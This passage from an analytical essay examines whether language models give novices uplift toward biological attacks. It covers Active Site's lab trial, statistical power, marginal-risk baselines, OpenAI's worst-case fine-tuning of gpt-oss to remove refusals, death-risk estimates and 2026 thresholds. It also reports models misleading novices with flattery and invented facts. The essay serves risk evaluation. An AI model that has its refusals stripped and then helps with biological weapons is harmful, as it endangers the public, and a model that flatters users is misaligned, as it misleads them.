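That is weaker evidence than winning 21 coin tosses out of 22, because a person who never starts a task also misses every later step in it, so an early lead carries through to the end. A separate analysis, which used the furthest step each person reached, put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

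The benefit is easiest to understand at the start of a task. A beginner with only a goal and an inventory full of unfamiliar names must first find out what the procedure consists of, and language models are good at turning a goal into a list of steps. More people with models began each task, and in cloning they made their first request for materials sooner. But the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

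In cell culture, the models' step-by-step instructions seem to have been good enough to follow. Half of the model group had succeeded after about 31 days, while the internet-only group took about 45 days to reach that point. Participants with models also typically needed three attempts, compared with four for the internet-only group. The models may have helped people correct errors, or they may have given better instructions to begin with.

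Cloning requires comparing long DNA sequences and working out which pieces fit together. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The extent of this damage became clearer in November 2026, when researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. The original study had recorded that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested cloning materials had asked for the correct ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many of them had asked for several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination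 of fragments, and another four joined the right fragments with the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 (41%) did, whereas the original count suggested a success rate of 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, compared with 14 in the internet-only group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose the right DNA are likely to be more careful at the bench too. The figures show that many people failed at a step that needed no manual skill, but they cover only the model group, so they don't show whether the models caused more wrong choices than web searches did.

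Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Votes for language models may have been split, since people used models from three companies, but the result still makes sense because a video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it, or what healthy cells look like. Sandbrink had doubted that chatbots could help with physical skill, and in this study the web offered some of that help for free. If the control group had been allowed only textbooks, the models would probably have looked more useful.

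Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped less than they had expected, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. These opinions may be better founded than those of users in RAND's and Meta's trials, because dead cells and failed sequencing results gave people regular evidence about the advice they had followed.

### What the trial could have missed

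Only 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the model group completed the core sequence, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and chose the size of the trial to give it 90% power to detect that difference. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the model group.

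Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to about 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, the trial would have needed a little over 300 people in each group, each taking part for two months.

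Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says its result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is right in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. As a ratio, though, the planned effect was about 2.1 (40.4% divided by 18.8%), which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial refuted the forecast that a quarter or more of novices with models would succeed, but not the forecast that models would double a novice's chance of success.

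The threat determines which of these matters. Raising the chance of success from 3% to 6% changes little for a single attempt, but if many people try, it doubles the expected number who succeed.

### Three tasks at 1.42 each

A ratio of 1.42 may seem modest, but the core sequence has three tasks. If the models raised the chance of success at each by that factor, and success at one task had no connection with success at another, the gain for the whole sequence would be

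1.42³ ≈ 2.9

So a nearly threefold effect could apparently hide behind small gains on single tasks. The trial gives good reasons not to believe this figure.

The tasks were not independent. If they had been, the share of the internet-only group completing all three would have been

0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 ≈ 0.012

which is about one person in 76. Five people did it, so the same people tended to succeed at everything. This is partly because some participants are abler, and partly because of the rules, since people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The virus producers' success rate therefore already includes any help they had with cell culture, and multiplying the two counts that help twice. In the extreme case where everyone who manages the hardest task also manages the other two, the ratio for the sequence is just the ratio for the hardest task, 1.42.

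When they planned the trial, the researchers also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production. They therefore expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to complete all three tasks, rather than the 13% they would have got by multiplying the expected success rates for each task (53%, 58.5% and 42%).

There is also no evidence that 1.42, an estimate for a typical task, applies to each of the three tasks. In cloning, the model group did slightly worse than the other group. Multiplying the three measured ratios gives 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54 ≈ 1.6, but this still wrongly assumes that the tasks are independent. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between people, estimates 1.32 for the sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is a better guide than 2.9, though it leaves open anything from a reduction in success of about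 30% to more than a doubling.

### Why the written gains shrank

The models in Active Site's trial came largely from the same families as those in Zhang and colleagues' written tests, where novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer. Some of the contrast between the two results comes from how the studies measured success. People earn credit for each right answer on a written test, but those who completed only two of the three tasks in the core sequence earned none. The laboratory measure closest to a written score is the count of steps, and the model group was ahead on it almost everywhere.

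The tests also differed in content and length. Several of the written tests used questions that a web search can't answer, whereas thousands of web pages and videos cover laboratory techniques such as cell culture. People in the laboratory also had eight weeks to find those pages, while most written tasks took hours. The cell culture results fit this explanation, since the internet-only group was about two weeks behind and some of its members caught up before the end.

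Tacit knowledge must be part of the explanation, as sceptics of chatbots would expect. But if it were the whole explanation, models should help least with hands-on tasks and most with choices a person can make at a desk. The trial found nearly the reverse. The clearest gain was in cell culture, which depends on sterile handling and a trained eye, and the models failed at picking DNA fragments from a list. People usually learn cell culture from a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group learned it without one. The researchers called this rate much higher than they had anticipated, even though their own plan had assumed 53%.

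Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, doubts that the skill behind good troubleshooting is as mysterious as the word "tacit" suggests. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says people may use the word because they can't keep track of so many scattered pieces of information without years of experience, whereas a model can. That could explain why models do so well on the Virology Capabilities Test, though a beginner may still be unable to use their answers.

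Novices' inability to spot wrong answers also explains some of the laboratory results. An expert who saw the models' advice on cloning might have noticed that the fragments couldn't fit together, but a beginner had no reason to doubt it and found out only after days of work. One wrong fragment ruins every later step of cloning, however well the person does it, whereas a wrong answer on a quiz loses only one mark.

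Weak prompting may have made this worse. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their cells and asked what was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models did. On written tasks, too, novices using models often did worse than the models did alone.

The evidence against this explanation is weak. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the true effect could be a large benefit or none. The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill, because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are thriving.

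I think the best explanation for most of the gap is wrong advice that novices couldn't recognise, combined with the longer time and the harsher scoring. This explanation is less reassuring than the one about tacit knowledge, because a better model can correct bad advice but can't supply manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. If so, we shouldn't assume that the result for 2025 models holds for later ones.

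Findings from the UK AI Security Institute already suggest that language models give novices more help in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's report as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". The article adds that the models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. If this holds up, it is important evidence about error correction, because most beginners would benefit even from a PhD-level expert's help.

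A trial needs a group without a model to show how much the model helped. In Active Site's trial, 42 of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture. If the researchers had run only the model group, they could have reported that more than two thirds of novices learned to grow human cells with the help of AI, which would have sounded alarming.

### Help for trained people

Both studies excluded trained virologists, who may pose the greatest risk. Seiichi Endo, the virologist who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, could not have taken part in either. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person.

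A trained person asks better questions than a novice, catches more errors and may need help with only one step. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic had experts probe their newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. If a model helps trained people first, a company that waits for a trial to show uplift in novices will recognise the risk late.

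The counterargument is that there are far more novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in a million would attempt an attack, and that a country has 250 million adults, of whom 250,000 have relevant training. That makes about 250 untrained attackers and, on average, a quarter of a trained one. If an untrained attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a trained one has a 1 in 10 chance, the expected number of successes is the same for both groups:

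250 × 0.0001 = 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025

Doubling either group's chance would then add the same amount of risk. Help for experts would matter more than help for novices if the trained group's success rate were higher, and less if it were lower. Nobody knows the real rates. Few trained people seem to want to carry out a biological attack, though. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet such attacks remain extremely rare.

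There is little evidence on whether trained people gain more. In OpenAI's written trial of GPT-4, experts gained more than students, but the experts also had a version that didn't refuse requests. In Active Site's trial, participants with more biology experience did not benefit detectably more from the models in cell culture, and the estimate suggested, if anything, that they benefited less. But all the participants were novices, so the trial could only compare people with very little experience to people with slightly more.

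A laboratory trial of trained people would be easier to interpret in one respect, because more of them would finish, and Active Site's trial had too few successes. Experts differ greatly, but researchers could compare each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for their written questions. Until someone runs such a trial with the models of 2025, the low completion rate among Boston undergraduates offers little reassurance about a biologist stuck on a single step.

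## 2024 to 2026: choosing what to compare a model with

The trials described so far compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. A company deciding whether to release an open-weight model can also compare it with models that anyone can already download, and this usually makes the release look safer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) allow both comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, where they define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search.

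### Six steps, applied to Llama 2

Kapoor and colleagues adapted methods from computer security into six steps for assessing whether an open model adds risk. They graded seven earlier studies against these steps, including the one in which Gopal and colleagues had people question Llama 2 (July 2023) about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus.

1. **Identify the threat.** Researchers should say who the attacker is, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model. Gopal and colleagues did at least part of this, since their participants played a bioterrorist looking for a particular virus.
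2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How likely was such a person to succeed before open models existed? Kapoor and colleagues found this step missing.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** For a virus, these include companies that screen orders for DNA. The study got at least partial credit here.
4. **Show evidence of marginal risk.** This means comparing what the attacker can do with and without the model, given those defences. Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group, and Kapoor and colleagues marked the step as absent.
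5. **Consider how easily society could defend against any new risk.** Better DNA screening would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from Llama 2 or a library. This step was also missing.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One assumption is that a lack of information is what stops such attackers. Kapoor and colleagues marked this step as absent too.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this doesn't make them wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase risk. For Llama 2, the closest substitute for the missing fourth step is RAND's trial of two unnamed models from the same summer, which was too small to rule out a modest gain. The marginal risk of Llama 2 in biology is therefore unproven, with only weak evidence that it is zero.

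The same steps can also show that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk, because open image models make such pictures much easier to produce than Photoshop does, and defending against them is hard. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders can use the models too.

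Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its fourth step also lets researchers choose the baseline, which may be the status quo or something else, such as the same model available only through a company's website. This choice has become more important since 2024, because the status quo now includes many models.

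### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In its January 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI used "existing resources (i.e., the internet)" as its baseline. By 2025, search pages contained answers written by language models, and Active Site had to block those answers for its control group. Otherwise, its trial would have partly compared newer models with older ones.

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it chose to compare it with other models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave extra weight to what the model would add to existing technology because a company can do little after releasing a model's weights. They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 (the May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

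Testing gpt-oss only as released would have been misleading. It scored zero on one set of written questions about biological attacks because it refused to answer, and an attacker could train it to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained a version that didn't refuse and was as good at biology as they could make it, and they gave it access to a web browser. They were imitating a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

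These are the results for the specially trained version on OpenAI's four biology tests:

| Test | Compared with the open models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | about level with Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| ProtocolQA | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | worse |
| Gryphon's written questions | too close to all three to separate | worse |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | significantly better | worse |

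SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the specially trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not given the rival models the same special training, which would probably have raised those models' scores, so the table may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. No people took part in the study, so it did not measure how much any of these models helps a person.

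Wallace and colleagues also looked at whether removing biology from the training data had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way. This is disappointing because keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is one of the few protections an attacker can't undo simply by removing its refusals.

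### Many small additions

Small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 20 points on a planning task with only the internet, and each new open model raises the score by 5 points. After eight releases they score 60. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only 5 points to what was already available, although the eight models together tripled the score.

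Imprecise tests make this worse. If two models each score about 70% on the 82 questions in Meta's version of ProtocolQA, chance alone can easily produce a gap of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 82) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points. Each of the eight 5-point increases would therefore look like noise. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one might never detect an increase at all.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) raised this worry about OpenAI's test in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He thought one of the biology results looked like a potentially substantial jump. In his view, OpenAI had released a better model because it was not *too much* better than the models already available, "and that process can then repeat". If less careful companies release more dangerous models, OpenAI's rule lets it do the same.

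Earlier open models from Meta and Chinese developers may have persuaded OpenAI to release its own. *gpt-oss*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, credits them with opening the path for OpenAI by showing that open models carried no risk. The history is too short to show that, because a danger that adds a fraction of a percent to the yearly chance of a catastrophe could easily go unnoticed for a few years. If the earlier releases did persuade OpenAI, they also increased risk indirectly by making later releases more likely.

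The reply to the objection is that a release can only add what was not already available. If an attacker can download DeepSeek R1, keeping an equally capable model private protects nobody. Mowshowitz also accepts this, writing that once someone else has made the situation dangerous, matching them "doesn't make it that much worse".

This reply is right about a single release if the new model is no better for an attacker, but equal test scores don't guarantee that. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, whereas gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion and can run on a single high-end processor. A smaller model may give more people the same ability, though Mowshowitz wasn't sure that this matters for malicious use.

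A government also can't learn from the reply how much danger has built up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar point in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025). He thought OpenAI had fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models. But he thought the overall level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes its standards because the others have.

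### Keeping a baseline without a model

One solution is to keep comparing models with the tools people had before chatbots. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as its baseline for judging help to novices. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond that baseline in creating a known biological threat. Because the baseline stays in 2021, eight small additions would be counted together as one large one.

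OpenAI applied both rules to gpt-oss. The model had to stay below the High capability threshold and add little to what existing open models could already do. Mowshowitz called this the right rule, provided that failing either test would really have stopped the release.

However, OpenAI based much of its argument on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High and which outscored gpt-oss on most of its tests. It didn't measure gpt-oss against people using the tools of 2021. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the mistake could carry over to gpt-oss, which might also be High. Greenblatt guessed that there was a 35% chance o3 would in hindsight count as High, and a 25% chance gpt-oss would.

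A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. Researchers can block chatbots, but they can't restore the web of 2021, and many web pages now contain model-written text. Participants used to asking chatbots may be worse at searching than people were in 2021, which would exaggerate uplift.

A trial could include both comparisons. One group would have only the internet, a second would have the internet and the best open model already released, and a third would have the internet and the new model. If the groups scored 20, 45 and 50, the new model would add 5 points to what attackers could already achieve, and models as a whole would add 30 to what they could achieve with the internet alone. The first figure would help a company decide whether to release the new model, and the second would help a government decide how much to spend on defences.

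### Which models can people now download?

The trials of 2025 mostly used closed models and found large gains on many written tasks, but no significant gain in how many novices finished a laboratory project. Whether these results now apply to open-weight models depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones.

The second update of the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by less than a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months in general capability. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so even with a lag of a full year, open models should have caught up with it by May 2026. Models as strong as those in the 2025 trials are therefore probably available to download now, but this is inferred from general capability and has not been shown in a trial.

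There is some direct evidence for biology. OpenAI released gpt-oss four months after o3, and the specially trained version matched o3 on average in SecureBio's tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on the tacit knowledge test. On the same test, the leading models, open and closed, came within five points of human experts.

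Test scores may overstate how capable gpt-oss is, though. A commenter on Greenblatt's post wrote that the model did worse than o4-mini on private and unusual tests and made things up at an "absurd rate". Greenblatt found this plausible. A model that invents facts could match o3 on a quiz and still help a novice less in a laboratory.

Someone using a downloaded model would also have to set up the web search and report-writing tools that some participants in the 2025 trials had, but they could remove the model's refusals.

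### From uplift to risk

To turn uplift into risk, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would cause:

expected deaths = attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

Righetti (2025) made such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The estimate covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic with a virus. He imagined a future AI system that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning. In this scenario, an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza.

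His model has six inputs. The table shows the first three, with and without the imagined system:

| Group | People | Share able to make the virus | Number per million of those able who would try each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
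| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives about 0.017 capable people who try each year, or one every 59 years. With the AI system, the figure is about 0.19 a year, or one every five years. The other three inputs are the chance that police or other obstacles stop the attempt, the chance a completed attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

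Righetti ran simulations using a range of values for the inputs. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over the possibilities. In most years nobody would die, but very rarely millions would. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

The number of graduates is the easiest input to check. Researchers can partly measure how many novices could do the laboratory work, as Active Site did. The remaining inputs depend heavily on judgement. Experts disagree about how likely known viruses are to cause an epidemic if released, and there are too few past attacks to estimate how many people would attempt one.

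Righetti assumed that the AI system would double the share of capable people without a biology PhD who try. If it made people more capable without changing that share, attempts would rise from 0.017 to about 0.10 a year instead of 0.19. About half of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motives, which uplift trials cannot check.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI system and 8,000 with it. Their agreement with Righetti is somewhat reassuring, but they had seen his reasoning, which may have drawn their estimates towards his.

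Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths also doesn't describe the models of 2025. His scenario requires a trial in which 10% more graduates can make such a virus, and plans that a panel like RAND's would rate as satisfactory. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain was only 6.9 percentage points, and that was on a simplified project. The 2025 models probably didn't meet the laboratory condition, at least for novices like those in the trial.

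Greenblatt's estimate for open models is much higher. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he wrote that releasing open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year in expectation. His baseline was a world where only closed models had that ability and good safeguards stopped them from helping.

He started from Covid-19, which he said had killed around 30 million people, and thought such open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives

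30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000

deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of a deadlier pandemic, so the total depends on how much "somewhat more" means. Greenblatt said the estimate was quite uncertain because it depended so much on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. News coverage of an early attack could also inspire imitators.

A commenter objected that terrorists could already cause far more damage by simpler means, but mostly don't try. This is a good reason to doubt that many would try to start a pandemic. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability.

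For gpt-oss, Greenblatt guessed about 2,000 expected deaths. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company releasing such models, or if the other companies releasing them were at least as careful. The estimate for the same model therefore changes with the baseline. Greenblatt still thought the release would save lives in the long run, because open models help outside researchers study how to keep much more powerful AI under control.

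OpenAI also cautions in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" and can't definitively predict misuse. Estimates like Righetti's and Greenblatt's are most useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about, but are too uncertain to settle whether to release a particular model.

### Thresholds proposed in 2026

Amazon proposed a numerical threshold for uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Uplift counts as "material" only if a model raises at least one score by 10% of that score's range (1 point on a scale from 0 to 10) and the gain is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch and when they improve an existing one. The control group has a traditional search engine,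 so the threshold doesn't move as rival models improve.

Amazon tested an unnamed model this way before its release. The 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

Impressive answers again did not reliably indicate uplift. Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans written with the model contained instructions at an expert's level or better. But the chemical plans showed no material uplift over the control group's.

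Amazon sets a clear threshold for an important effect, but its trial could miss effects of that size. For chemical plans written from scratch, 45 people had the model and 92 did not. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the researchers correct for 20 comparisons, a true gain of 1 point would reach significance only about 39% of the time. Requiring a second significant result makes a miss even more likely.

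The test of improving a plan has a different flaw. Participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, but nobody revised a plan without it. Some of the improvement may have come from having another day to work on the plan, much as practice may have helped the novices in Meta's hacking trial.

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote a proposal specifically for open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that the threshold for a dangerous capability should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor or withdraw an open model. Like OpenAI's tests, theirs would cover what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into.

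The proposal sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers could release a green model openly. They would limit access to a yellow one or release it in stages, as happened with GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before its weights became public. They would suspend the release of a red one. Concordia AI and Z.AI prefer to separate the zones by an overall judgement of uplift, who might misuse the model and how well society could cope, rather than by a single figure for uplift.

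They also want developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up. If the review used a fixed baseline, it would address the objection to comparing each release only with the last. But they recommend lighter testing for open models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. By late 2026, a new open model with the abilities of o3 could qualify for lighter testing, although it would help a novice as much as it would have in April 2025.
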